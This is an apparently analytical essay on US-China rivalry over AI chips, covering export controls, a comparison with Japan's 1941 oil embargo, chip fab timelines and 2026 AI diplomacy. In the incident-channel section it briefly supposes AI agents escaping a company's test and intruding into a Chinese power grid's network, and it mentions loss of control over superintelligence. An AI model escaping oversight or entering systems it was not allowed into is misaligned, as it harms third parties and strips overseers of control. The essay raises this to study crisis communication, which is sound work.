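L can be larger than B because a country that has reorganised its economy around imports is worse off without them than if it had never bought them. If B is 4 and L is 6, the expected value is positive only when s is above 60%. It is +2 when s is 80% and −2 when s is 40%. If the state is twice as dependent, so that B and L both double, the expected values become +4 and −4. Greater dependence therefore makes a state more peaceful if it is optimistic about continued imports, but more dangerous if it is pessimistic about them.

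For AI chips, s is probably low, since Washington has so often switched between banning, restricting and allowing their sale. China's dependence is harder to judge. It is high for ordinary chips, many of which come from Taiwan, but the controls have forced Chinese companies to manage without most of Nvidia's best products. According to Copeland's theory, China's efforts to replace foreign chips should eventually make it less likely to fight for access to them. The most dangerous period would be before then, while China still needed foreign chips but no longer expected to get them.

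The theory is hard to test, because leaders seldom write down what they expect from trade, and scholars who know that a war followed may read too much pessimism into the records. Governments also often cut off trade because they expect an attack, so an embargo followed by a war doesn't prove that the embargo caused it. Western countries denied advanced technology to the Soviet Union for four decades without provoking a war, but the Soviet economy depended on them very little and both sides had nuclear weapons.

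### Japan in 1941

Japan is the best-known case of an embargo followed by war. In 1941 it got about 80% of its oil from the United States. Washington had started restricting aviation fuel and scrap metal the year before, because of Japan's war in China and its advance into northern Indochina. When Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets, and by early August the freeze had become a complete oil embargo. Britain and the Dutch government in exile, which controlled the oil fields of the East Indies, joined in.

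Admiral Nagano Osami, the navy's chief of staff, told the emperor at the end of July that Japan had enough oil for about two years, or 18 months if it went to war. Every month of talks used up fuel that the fleet would need, while American shipyards were building a much larger navy. In early September Japan's leaders agreed to prepare for war by late October, unless diplomacy succeeded first. They planned to capture the East Indies and cripple the American fleet at Pearl Harbor so that it couldn't interfere.

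In November Japan offered to leave southern Indochina in return for oil. American officials drafted a three-month truce that would have allowed limited sales, but Secretary of State Cordell Hull dropped it and demanded that Japan withdraw from China and all of Indochina. Japan attacked on 7 December, four months after the embargo. It still had more than a year's oil left, but it couldn't wait for that to run out because it needed the oil to fight.

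Historians disagree about whether Roosevelt intended a total embargo. Jonathan Utley argued that he wanted a flexible freeze, and that officials led by Dean Acheson turned it into a total embargo by refusing to release the money for Japanese purchases. Waldo Heinrichs thought Roosevelt meant to be tough, partly to keep Japan from attacking the Soviet Union while the Soviets were fighting Germany. Copeland also emphasises this concern about the Soviet Union. If Utley is right, officials who apply controls more strictly than their president intended can cause a crisis that he didn't choose.

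They also disagree about how much the embargo mattered. Copeland traces Japan's fears to the trade barriers of the 1930s. Michael Barnhart goes back further, to officers who concluded from the First World War that Japan had to control its own raw materials. Eri Hotta stresses leaders who privately doubted that Japan could win but wouldn't say so to one another. Before the embargo began, Japan had already decided, on 2 July, to advance south at the risk of war with Britain and the United States. The embargo gave Japan a deadline and so probably brought the war forward, but it didn't create the ambitions behind it. American oil had been fuelling Japan's war in China, so continued sales would have done harm too.

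### Where the comparison with Japan fails

The most important difference is that Japan could use what it captured. Dutch engineers wrecked many wells and refineries before they fled, but by 1943 the fields were producing roughly three-quarters of what they had in 1940, although American submarines then sank the tankers carrying the oil home. TSMC's fabs would probably stand idle without foreign machines, parts and engineers, so a shortage of chips gives China a much weaker reason to invade Taiwan than a shortage of oil gave Japan to seize the fields.

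| | Japan and oil in 1941 | China and AI chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The stock after a complete cut-off | Shrinks, because ships and aircraft burn it | Still grows, because Huawei keeps making chips |
| What else the embargo stops | Most of Japan's foreign trade | Very little of China's other trade |
| Ways to retaliate without war | Few | Rare earths and other minerals |
| Fighting already under way | A war in China since 1937 | None |
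| Risk of nuclear war | None | Serious |

China's compute would grow by roughly 45% in a year from Huawei's expected output alone, or by about 11% if Huawei also lost foreign memory. China would fall behind the United States, but it would not face a deadline after which it could no longer act, so its leaders could wait much longer than Japan's did.

However, China's position is more dangerous than Japan's was in one respect. China could slow American AI by stopping Taiwan's fabs, whereas Japan couldn't stop American shipbuilding by capturing the East Indies. The chip controls have also reduced what China would lose by stopping the fabs.

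Beijing's claim to Taiwan is also much older than the controls. When Trump visited China in May 2026, Xi called Taiwan the most important issue between the two countries, according to Chinese state media reports cited by the Council on Foreign Relations.

### Would selling chips calm Beijing?

If controls can provoke a rival, selling it chips might reassure it, but the sales would also give it more compute. The forum post *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* puts the cap under the January rule at about 900,000 H200-equivalents. It estimates that sales on that scale would roughly triple the compute China would otherwise add in a year. With Epoch AI's higher estimate for Huawei, the sales would about double it.

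On the figures used for Taiwan, after a year with no imports or smuggling, China would have 2.9 million H100-equivalents and the United States 36 million, a US lead of 12.4 to 1. Selling China 900,000 H200s would reduce that lead to 9.5 to 1. If λ is 0.6, the sales would make Chinese AI research about 18% faster, and the United States could still do research 3.9 times as fast as China, down from 4.5 times.

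Sales could also leave American companies with fewer chips. IFP calculates that if manufacturers couldn't get more memory, American buyers would lose newer chips with 1.7 times the computing power of each H200 made for China. Making 900,000 H200s would therefore take about 1.5 million H100-equivalents from American buyers, and the American lead would fall to 9.1 to 1. Selling China newer chips would reduce the lead more. IFP estimates that allowing sales of the B30A, a cut-down version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip, would shrink the American advantage in new compute for 2026 from 31 times to less than 4.

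Washington can therefore tolerate a capped sale of older chips, but the sale may not ease tensions much. On Copeland's theory, Beijing would have to expect the supply to last, and the reversals since April 2025 have taught it the opposite. Beijing also restricted the H20 once Washington allowed its sale, and later held up the H200, partly to protect demand for Chinese chips. It has refused most of what it was offered, so it evidently doesn't consider access to American chips worth fighting for.

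Renting is the safest way for Washington to share compute because Washington can withdraw access within days, but that would also make rented compute the least reassuring kind for Beijing. The November rule may show how Beijing responds to losing it. Rented chips make up about 36% of ChinaTalk's total for China, so losing all of them would slow Chinese AI research by roughly a quarter if λ is 0.6. Sudden losses like this are the most dangerous kind in the model, but Beijing's first response was to keep talking. Beijing may not have felt the full effect yet, since exporters and data centres are still working out what the rule forbids.

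Janet Egan and Michelle Nie of CNAS argue that restricting chips limits what China can acquire today, while restricting chipmaking machines limits what it can produce for years. Selling machines would reassure Beijing more than selling chips would, because China could keep using them if Washington later stopped the sales, at least until they needed foreign parts. But it would also give China far more compute in the long run.

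Chip sales of any kind can help keep relations calm while both governments expect slow AI progress. If American leaders came to expect an intelligence explosion, they would probably stop all chip exports, and Beijing would lose its supply just when it had most reason to be afraid.

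## Can states build enough compute at home in time?

A state that makes its own chips has less to fear from an embargo or a war over Taiwan, and it can build the factories without attacking anyone. But this is slow. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that developing a new manufacturing process, building the capacity and reaching volume production now takes five to seven years. The United States may be able to make some complete AI chips without Taiwan from about 2028. China already makes its own, but far too few of them. Much of what both countries have announced would come too late for a short intelligence explosion that began in 2028.

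### What American factories make now

TSMC's first fab in Arizona has produced chips in volume since late 2024. The company has finished building a second and is installing the machines. Volume production should start there in the third quarter of 2027, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that a third fab will receive its machines from September 2027 and that workers are preparing the site for a fourth. If installing and testing the machines takes as long at the third fab as at the second, the third could start production around the middle of 2028.

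The Korea Times' *Trump heads to Arizona next week for high-stakes expansion* (2026) reports that Trump planned to speak at the groundbreaking for a fifth phase on 4 December 2026. Most of the rest is still only planned. In July TSMC added $100 billion to its Arizona plans, bringing the total to $265 billion. Wei said the added money would probably pay for four or more extra plants, but he gave no firm schedule. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks* describes another possible site in Texas, which would open in 2031 and reach full operation in 2032. TSMC has applied for a tax break there but hasn't committed to building.

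Other companies are also expanding. Jacobs writes in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical* that Samsung is spending about $45 billion on two fabs in Taylor, Texas, with Tesla as its first major customer. Intel put its most advanced process, 18A, into mass production in Arizona in 2025 and has proposed a campus in Ohio that could cost $100 billion. Elon Musk wants his own factory, Terafab, to make chips in volume in the second half of 2028, though he admits the date is very uncertain.

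A few fabs could make a lot of AI processors. Tom's Hardware assumes that one modern production module handles about 20,000 wafers a month. If each wafer yields processors equivalent to 50 H100s, which is roughly right for Nvidia's Blackwell generation, one module could make the equivalent of 12 million H100s a year, about half of Nvidia's expected output for 2026. In an emergency, TSMC's first Arizona fab could therefore supply a large share of American AI processors if Apple, Qualcomm and its other customers gave up their capacity there.

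Those processors would still need packaging, and the first AI wafer that TSMC made for Nvidia in Phoenix had to go to Taiwan for it. Amkor, an American packaging company, is building a plant in Arizona that could do this work. It broke ground in October 2025 and aimed to start production in early 2028. Customers have since asked for more space than the first phase will have, so in September 2026 Amkor announced a second phase almost twice as large. That phase is due to be completed at the end of 2029, according to ABC15's *Amkor nearly doubles Peoria investment to $12B as customer demand fills capacity*.

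The big chip companies evidently want the plant. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S* (2026) reports that TSMC signed a ten-year agreement with Amkor in June. Nvidia followed in July with a $1.5 billion deal. TSMC also plans its own packaging plant in Arizona. Wei says a shortage of packaging now limits his customers' growth, and he welcomes EMIB-T, a rival technique, because it would let TSMC sell more wafers.

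American memory production will also take time. In December 2025, Micron expected the first wafers from its new Idaho fab in mid-2027 and supplies from New York around 2030. SK Hynix plans to start assembling high-bandwidth memory in Indiana in 2028. Until then, most of this memory will come from South Korea. A blockade of Taiwan would not necessarily interrupt that supply, but a wider war in the region probably would.

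### Tariffs, subsidies and a stake in Intel

The Biden administration mostly paid companies to build in America. The CHIPS Act of 2022 authorised $52 billion in subsidies, and some of the money went to TSMC's Arizona project, which was already under way. Companies can also claim a federal tax credit of 35% on qualifying costs if they begin construction before the end of 2026. That deadline may help explain why TSMC scheduled a groundbreaking for December.

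Trump has relied more on threats. In April 2025 he announced a 32% tariff on Taiwanese goods, which he later reduced, and left the chip rate to be settled separately. American officials then used the prospect of higher duties to press Taipei and TSMC. Jacobs reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wanted to move about 40% of Taiwan's chipmaking to the United States. He told executives to buy half their chips from American fabs or face a 100% tariff on imports that broke the rule. Under a later trade arrangement, Taiwanese chipmakers could avoid some tariffs by committing to make chips in the United States. Taiwan's government pledged $250 billion in credit guarantees to help them do so.

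The US government took a 10% stake in Intel in return for $8.9 billion it had already promised the company. It wanted to keep at least one American manufacturer of leading-edge processors in business in case the country lost access to those made in Taiwan.

It is hard to tell how much this pressure achieved. Wei says TSMC's schedule depends on demand, and the company announced its latest $100 billion when it already had more orders than it could fill. But overseas fabs are less profitable. On the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the finance chief said they would lower TSMC's gross margin by two to three percentage points at first and by three to four later, so the company would probably have put more of its new capacity in Taiwan if nobody had pushed it.

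Trump has said he expects the United States to have half of the chipmaking business by the end of his term in 2029, which seems out of reach. According to Jacobs, the projects under way would raise American capacity by about 50% by 2030 but leave the country with only about 10% of world output. These figures cover chips of all kinds, and the American share should be higher for the most advanced ones. TechSpot's *TSMC pushes 2 nm manufacturing ahead of schedule, fast-tracks Arizona buildout* reports that about 30% of TSMC's output from 2-nanometre and newer processes will come from the United States once its Arizona site is complete. TSMC is also building 13 fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan.

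### China has the power but not the chips

Huawei estimates that its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to Eric Xu, one of its chairmen, in ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*. However, few of Nvidia's chips were entering China legally. Xu also admits that Huawei can't make enough chips even for Chinese customers, so it doesn't plan large exports. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that Huawei recently raised the price of one model, the Ascend 950DT, by 60% and blamed a shortage of components.

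DeepSeek plans to run its models on at least 160,000 of these chips in Inner Mongolia. By Huawei's own specifications, each has about half the 8-bit arithmetic speed of an H100, so the order is equivalent to at least about 80,000 H100s. That is about 9% of Huawei's expected output for 2026, so a few large customers could quickly use up the supply.

Huawei plans to release the Ascend 960 in 2027 and the Ascend 970 in 2028, each with twice the computing power of its predecessor. The 960 would roughly match Nvidia's H100, five years after the H100 began shipping. If Huawei sold as many chips each year as in 2026, its output would rise from about 0.9 million H100-equivalents to 1.8 million in 2027 and 3.5 million in 2028. The total computing power of chips sold worldwide has been growing faster, about 2.5-fold a year, so Huawei would still fall further behind.

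Huawei may also struggle to keep up its supply of chips. SMIC, which manufactures them, has no EUV machines and has to expose the finest layers several times with older equipment, which takes longer and ruins more chips. According to press reports in early 2025, about 40% of Ascend processors worked, up from 20% a year earlier, but neither company publishes its yields.

Huawei hopes to make up for the older machines with a new chip design called LogicFolding. It claims the design raised the transistor density of its latest phone chip by 53.5%, according to Global Times' *Huawei’s Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* (2026). Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* reports that Huawei wants to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. TSMC plans to start volume production of its own 1.4-nanometre process in 2028, so Huawei would be three years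 behind in density even if it met its target.

Memory is still the tightest limit. The Ascend 950 is the first Huawei AI chip to use memory the company designed itself, but Huawei has said little about how much of it Chinese factories can make. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output of chips without foreign memory to be 1% of Nvidia's output. If Huawei began shipping far more than that, China would have solved its most serious supply problem.

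China's big advantage is electricity. It generates more than twice as much as the United States, and in 2024 it added over 400 gigawatts of generating capacity while the United States added about 50. All the world's AI data centres need only tens of gigawatts. China can therefore run less efficient chips in very large groups, and Huawei says it will soon be able to link as many as 100,000 chips. But electricity can't make up for a shortage of chips. It will help China most if Chinese factories eventually make so many chips that electricity becomes the limit on compute.

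Some American companies may reach that limit first. Wei said TSMC checks customers' progress on buildings and racks to make sure its chips don't end up in storage. If new American data centres have to wait for power, chips from Arizona could sit unused when the government wants them.

### Data centres in partner countries

American companies can avoid some of these delays by building abroad. The Gulf states offer money, energy and fast permits. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that could eventually use 5 gigawatts, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. In November 2025 the US government authorised state-backed companies in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips each. Together, those chips would provide perhaps 1% or 2% of the world's compute.

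Such sites add to the compute that the United States and its partners can use, but they don't reduce American dependence on Taiwan, because their chips come from the same factories. They are also easier to attack than sites in America, as Iran's strikes on Amazon's buildings showed. A government that wouldn't attack a site in Tennessee might risk attacking one in Abu Dhabi. The host government could also demand concessions in a crisis or refuse to let the United States use the chips for military work.

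China has fewer options abroad. Its companies have relied on renting American chips in Southeast Asia, but Washington's November rule may end that access. Huawei is exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt, but every chip it sends there leaves one fewer for China.

Factories in friendly countries do more to spread the risk. TSMC expects to start making 3-nanometre chips at its second Japanese factory in 2028, according to 聯合新聞網's *魏哲家：台積電亞利桑那州第二座晶圓廠 2027年第3季量產進度優預期*. Japan is within range of Chinese missiles and might join a war over Taiwan, so these chips would be less secure than chips from Arizona. They would still help during a blockade of Taiwan that didn't spread.

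### Which projects would be ready in time?

Forecasts for automated AI research differ by decades. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, has AI systems taking over AI research during 2027. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. Most experts have been more cautious. AI researchers in a large 2023 survey gave, on average, an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Automated AI research would presumably come earlier but could still be many years away.

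Suppose an intelligence explosion starts in January 2028. A new factory's chips can't be used as soon as volume production begins, because each wafer spends months in the fab and the chips then need packaging, assembly and installation. The table allows six months for this. Where companies have given only a year or a quarter, the month is a guess.

| Project | Assumed start of volume production | Months of use in a one-year explosion | Months of use in a four-year explosion |
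|---|---|---|---|
| China: Huawei's Ascend 960 | March 2027 | 12 | 48 |
| United States: TSMC's second Arizona fab | August 2027 | 11 | 47 |
| United States: Amkor's first packaging phase | February 2028 | 5 | 41 |
| United States: TSMC's third Arizona fab | July 2028 | 0 | 36 |
| China: Huawei's Ascend 970 | July 2028 | 0 | 36 |
| United States: Terafab | October 2028 | 0 | 33 |
| United States: Amkor's second packaging phase | July 2030 | 0 | 12 |
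| United States: TSMC's proposed Texas fab | July 2031 | 0 | 0 |

The second Arizona fab looks useful even in a one-year explosion, but only while Taiwan can package its wafers. If a war closed Taiwan's packaging plants, the wafers would have to wait until Amkor could package them, and the 11 months would shrink to about five.

A government that expected a one-year explosion in 2028 would therefore gain nothing from the third Arizona fab or any project due after it. It would do better to speed up packaging, stockpile memory and connect data centres to the grid. Sherry Hsiao of the Council on Foreign Relations doubts that Taiwanese investment will make a meaningful difference before the AI contest reaches a decisive stage, partly because Arizona is short of workers and water. On this schedule, she is right about a short explosion that begins soon, but in a four-year explosion most of these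 projects would contribute for at least a year.

If automated research arrived around 2035, every project in the table would have been running for years. The United States could have a nearly complete supply chain at home by then. China might also have its own advanced lithography machines, which Epoch AI doesn't expect before 2030, and could finally use its surplus electricity. A later arrival is therefore better for China's programme, because China has more of its supply chain left to build than the United States does.

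### Does a half-finished programme invite an attack?

Once complete, American chip production would remove much of what China could gain in AI by attacking Taiwan. In the earlier estimates, China gained nothing relative to the United States from a year-long stoppage if American companies could still get about 60% of their planned new chips.

Reaching that share is difficult because demand keeps growing. On the same estimates, the United States would add 21.6 million H100-equivalents in the first year. With additions growing 2.5-fold each year, it would plan to add 135 million in the third. Three Arizona fabs of the size assumed above could supply processors for 36 million, or 27% of that, if they made nothing else and had enough packaging and memory. Better chip designs would raise the figure, but the United States would probably still be vulnerable to a blockade in 2029, though much less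 so than today.

China could see this protection coming, because TSMC tells investors when it expects each fab to open, and its Texas application lists planned spending year by year until 2032. A Chinese government that wanted to slow American AI would therefore have a window in which acting is more attractive than it will be later.

Most of the change would be gradual because the fabs open one at a time. In the preventive-war model, gradual decline is less dangerous than a sudden loss. Packaging could bring a faster change. Until a large American packaging plant opens, most AI wafers from Arizona are of little use without packaging in Taiwan. Once it opens, the United States could turn wafers from several existing fabs into finished chips within months, up to the plant's capacity. A government planning an attack to deny chips to America might therefore see early 2028 as a deadline, very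 close to OpenAI's target for automated research. Intel already packages advanced chips in New Mexico, so the deadline is less sharp.

Washington's interest in Taiwan could create the opposite incentive, for China to wait. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in January 2026 that a blockade of the island or the destruction of its chip industry would be "an economic apocalypse". As long as American leaders believe this, they have a strong reason to defend Taiwan. But a future president with enough chips from Arizona might decide that Taiwan was not worth a war with a nuclear power, and China would then face less resistance.

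Taiwan has a reason to prevent this, and its politicians have debated limits on how advanced TSMC's overseas fabs can be. The current schedule already leaves a gap. By 2031, when the Texas fab might start with 2-nanometre chips, TSMC would have been making 1.4-nanometre chips in volume for about three years. American companies would still want Taiwan's newest chips but could survive without them, which might matter more to a government deciding whether to go to war.

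Which incentive is stronger depends on what Beijing wants. It would do best to act before the new plants opened if it wanted Taiwan mainly to slow American AI, but to wait for American interest in the island to fade if it wanted unification. Unification is a much older goal, so production in the United States probably makes an early crisis less likely on balance. That could change if Chinese leaders expected a decisive American breakthrough around 2028, because waiting for Washington to lose interest would seem too risky.

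An insulated United States might also take more risks. It could, for example, impose a complete chip embargo on China or support Taiwan more openly, because Chinese retaliation against the island would do less damage to American AI. Beijing might see such moves as the start of the confrontation it had feared, even if Washington saw them as firmness that its safer position allowed.

### A China that no longer needs Taiwan's chips

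China's progress towards its own compute supply could make it either more patient or more willing to fight. A government that expects to grow stronger has little reason to start a preventive war. Xu concedes that Chinese chips are slower than imported ones but says that their supply is guaranteed. If Chinese leaders also expect their fabs to improve and their electricity to matter more, they can wait for the American lead to shrink. A column in The Straits Times suggests that Xi may think time is on his side. It quotes an American intelligence assessment that Chinese leaders don't currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and have no fixed timeline for unification.

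The same column also gives the opposite argument, that export controls may have pushed China to build its own chips, so that disrupting America's chip supply would do China less harm. In the preventive-war model, leaders attack on weaker evidence of decline when they expect a war to do them less harm.

Both arguments can be right under different forecasts. If AI advances slowly and China is catching up, Beijing has no decline to prevent, so it hardly matters that a war would hurt China less. If AI advances quickly, China could survive without Taiwan's factories and still be falling behind the United States, which is more dangerous than either dependence on those factories or parity with the United States.

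China can't yet build enough compute at home. Huawei can't get enough Chinese-made memory, and SMIC still depends on foreign machines and parts that a war would cut off. Independence in chips also wouldn't protect China's other trade, which accounts for far more of what it would lose in a war. So for the next few years, Chinese leaders can't assume that a war over Taiwan would do China little harm, even if they think they could replace the lost chips.

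They can also slow the American programme without using force against Taiwan. Chipmaking machines contain rare-earth metals, whose export Beijing already controls. According to a Reuters report cited by Observer, TSMC has begun to look for equipment that uses less of these metals, but its talks with suppliers are at an early stage. As long as the machines need these metals, Beijing can put pressure on fabs in Arizona by restricting exports.

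## Can diplomacy or shared access prevent a crisis?

The United States and China can reach an agreement much faster than either can build a chip fab. In 2026 they began formal talks on AI and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but they accepted no limits on chips, training or research. The channel could clear up a misunderstanding, but it would do little to reassure a government that expected its rival's intelligence explosion to leave it defenceless.

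### What an agreement has to change

On 1 December 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said that the United States was not "pursuing the strangulation of China". The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that he also insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region. He may have been sincere, but Beijing can't hold a later president to his words, and this kind of commitment problem makes preventive wars possible.

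An agreement can reduce a declining state's reason to attack a rising rival in two ways. It can make the rising state's promises believable, for example by letting the declining state inspect its rival's data centres or by giving it something the rival can't take back. It can also make the shift in power smaller or slower. In the preventive-war model, either a slower decline or a guaranteed share of the stake can remove the reason to attack, so a useful agreement doesn't have to stop AI progress or make the two countries equal.

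An agreement to pause advanced AI research needs inspections that catch cheating in time. Suppose two countries stop their most advanced research and one secretly resumes it at ten times today's pace. If the other notices after two weeks, the cheater has gained about five months of ordinary progress. If it notices after three months, the cheater has gained two and a half years, compared with only three months at today's pace. Inspections that are good enough for 2026 could therefore be far too slow once an intelligence explosion begins, and the honest country would still need time to restart its own work.

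### Would either country hold back if the other did?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence defeats itself, even on the premises of people who want America to race. They accept that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. But they reject the pessimistic view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does.

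A rival that understood the stakes would have reason to attack a US superintelligence project before it succeeded. An AI able to overpower other countries' armies would be catastrophic if its developers lost control of it, and the few people in charge of it could use it to overpower their own country's democratic institutions. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war. Rivals might not have realized what superintelligence means, but then there would be no one to race against. Washington might deceive them about its progress, but that is unlikely for a project of that size. Or rivals might think they could win, but only if the race were so close that nobody could spare time for safety.

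Katzke and Futerman conclude that each country would rather see no superintelligence than build it first. That makes the race a trust dilemma, in which racing is the better choice only if the other side races too. The tables below list the row country's payoff first. The prisoner's dilemma uses the earlier numbers from the racing game by Abraham and colleagues at RAND, with a shared cost of 1, and the trust dilemma uses Katzke and Futerman's numbers.

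| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| Race | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

| Trust dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| Race | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, which are only illustrative, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. RAND's game is also a trust dilemma when the shared cost is 3, but a country has to be at least two-thirds sure that its rival will hold back before it does so itself. Two governments that both prefer restraint could therefore still end up racing if they don't trust each other enough.

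Their argument depends on winning the race being worse than mutual restraint. Put mutual restraint at 10 and disaster at 0, let W be the value of being the only country with a superintelligence under control, and let r be the chance that building it ends in disaster. A country whose rival holds back will race anyway if:

(1 − r) × W > 10

Katzke and Futerman assume that states want security, not expansion, so W is about 10 and even a small risk favours restraint. If leaders also value dominance and W is 15, they will race unless r is above one-third. American rhetoric makes the higher value plausible. Trump has promised a "decisive and enduring" advantage, and Katzke and Futerman themselves quote Amodei's hope for "robust military superiority". Even one such government would prevent the cooperation that a trust dilemma allows, because its rival would have good reason not to trust it.

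A hypothetical example shows how much an agreement would have to achieve. American leaders see a 10% chance that building superintelligence would end in disaster, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't, which they consider just as bad. They will therefore build it unless an agreement brings the second figure below 10%. If they thought the risk of building it was only 2%, even a 3% chance of undetected Chinese cheating would be too high. Leaders who trust their own engineers therefore need stricter inspections than leaders who fear the technology.

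### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May and announced a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", which has so far mostly produced new trade and investment bodies. Separate talks on AI began in September. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that officials held the first round during trade negotiations in the United States, and the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng led it.

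Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from the website ChinaTechNews, quotes both governments' accounts. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", which China's State Council called an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese text didn't adopt it. Trump uses the term for any AI, so the American name is weak evidence of what the talks will cover.

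The next exchange was due by the end of November. 聯合新聞網 reported that the two sides had settled on 27 November. As of early December, neither government seems to have announced a result, so they may have postponed the meeting or held it quietly.

The leaders discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks included this. China's account said only that AI should stay under human control and named no military limits, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Joe Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The agreement Bessent described covers far more, but nobody has explained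 whether a commander would have to approve every strike or just the operation as a whole.

The two militaries have been holding their own talks. Defence officials discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and naval safety in Shanghai later that month. They are also working on a memorandum about preventing accidents. The Korea Times attributes the memorandum's slow progress to differing views within the American administration.

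The two governments have had quite a lot of contact despite their dispute over chips. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead even though Washington's rule on remote access to chips took effect the same day. But nothing they agreed would slow an intelligence explosion or let either side see one coming.

### What an incident channel can do

Suppose AI agents from an American company escape from a test, as OpenAI's did in July, and get into a Chinese power company's network. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche as saying it is unclear how Washington would convince Beijing that this wasn't a deliberate attack. If the two governments had a working channel, American officials could admit that the agents came from an American company, explain how to block them and report when that company had shut them down.

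Chinese engineers could check much of that against their own network records, and see whether the intrusion stopped when the Americans said it would, but they couldn't verify intent. A government could pass off a real cyberattack as an accident, or keep quiet about an embarrassing accident. Either would gain it little, perhaps a few days of confusion, and claiming an accident would be hard to do twice. An incident channel can therefore be worth having even between governments that don't trust each other.

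A communication channel between Beijing and Washington would help by preventing mistakes. If it cleared up half of the false alarms in the earlier example, the chance of at least one unresolved false alarm within five years would fall from 70% to about 45%. But if Beijing correctly fears that American AI is rapidly improving itself, a call to Washington would not remove the reason for that fear.

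The current channel may be inadequate even for the easier task. Neither government has published a definition of an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who would be at each end of the line. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements also don't explain what should happen after an alert.

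China has also cut off contact during crises. It suspended a military hotline in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. While the hotline was suspended, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two countries agreed to restore the hotline only in November 2023, and UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that they have used it little since. If Beijing closes the hotline to show anger about Taiwan, it would be unavailable in a crisis over Taiwan, when it would be needed most.

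Another weakness of the AI talks is that they are part of the trade negotiations and are led by finance and trade officials. A quarrel over tariffs could interrupt them, and Bessent would probably not be the first person to learn of a cyberattack. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. Routine messages about small incidents would help officials learn whom to call and what a normal answer looks like.

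### Guaranteed access to chips or AI services

A country that is ahead could promise its rival a share of the benefits. If China knew it could always buy advanced chips or use the best American models, it would have less to fear from an American breakthrough.

Trump made a weak promise of this kind in November. He told Fox News that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced (HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*). If an intelligence explosion happened before then, the chips would arrive after the contest was over. Trump's term also ends in January 2029, so his successor might have to decide whether to honor the offer.

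Washington can't take back a chip once it is in a Chinese data centre, so its promise of access is believable at least for the chips it has already delivered. But China can use those chips for anything, including competing in the AI race. With AI services, the American provider can record what Chinese customers do, but it can also cut them off at any time, which is the same drawback for Beijing as renting chips.

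Buyers can count chips as they arrive, and would notice a halt in deliveries within weeks. Cheating on a deal for AI services would be harder to detect, because the provider could sell China last year's model and keep its best one for internal research. Chinese testers couldn't measure the withheld model, which in a fast intelligence explosion could be years of ordinary progress ahead. Verifying a promise of equal access would therefore require inspectors inside the company.

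Shared access has a precedent in nuclear fuel. In 1963 the United States promised to supply an Indian power station for about thirty years, but it stopped doing so after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and Congress tightened the law in 1978. Partly because of worries about cutoffs like this, the International Atomic Energy Agency has since 2019 kept a fuel reserve in Kazakhstan for countries whose suppliers fail to deliver. The equivalent for AI would be a large data centre in a neutral country that China could use whatever the United States decided.

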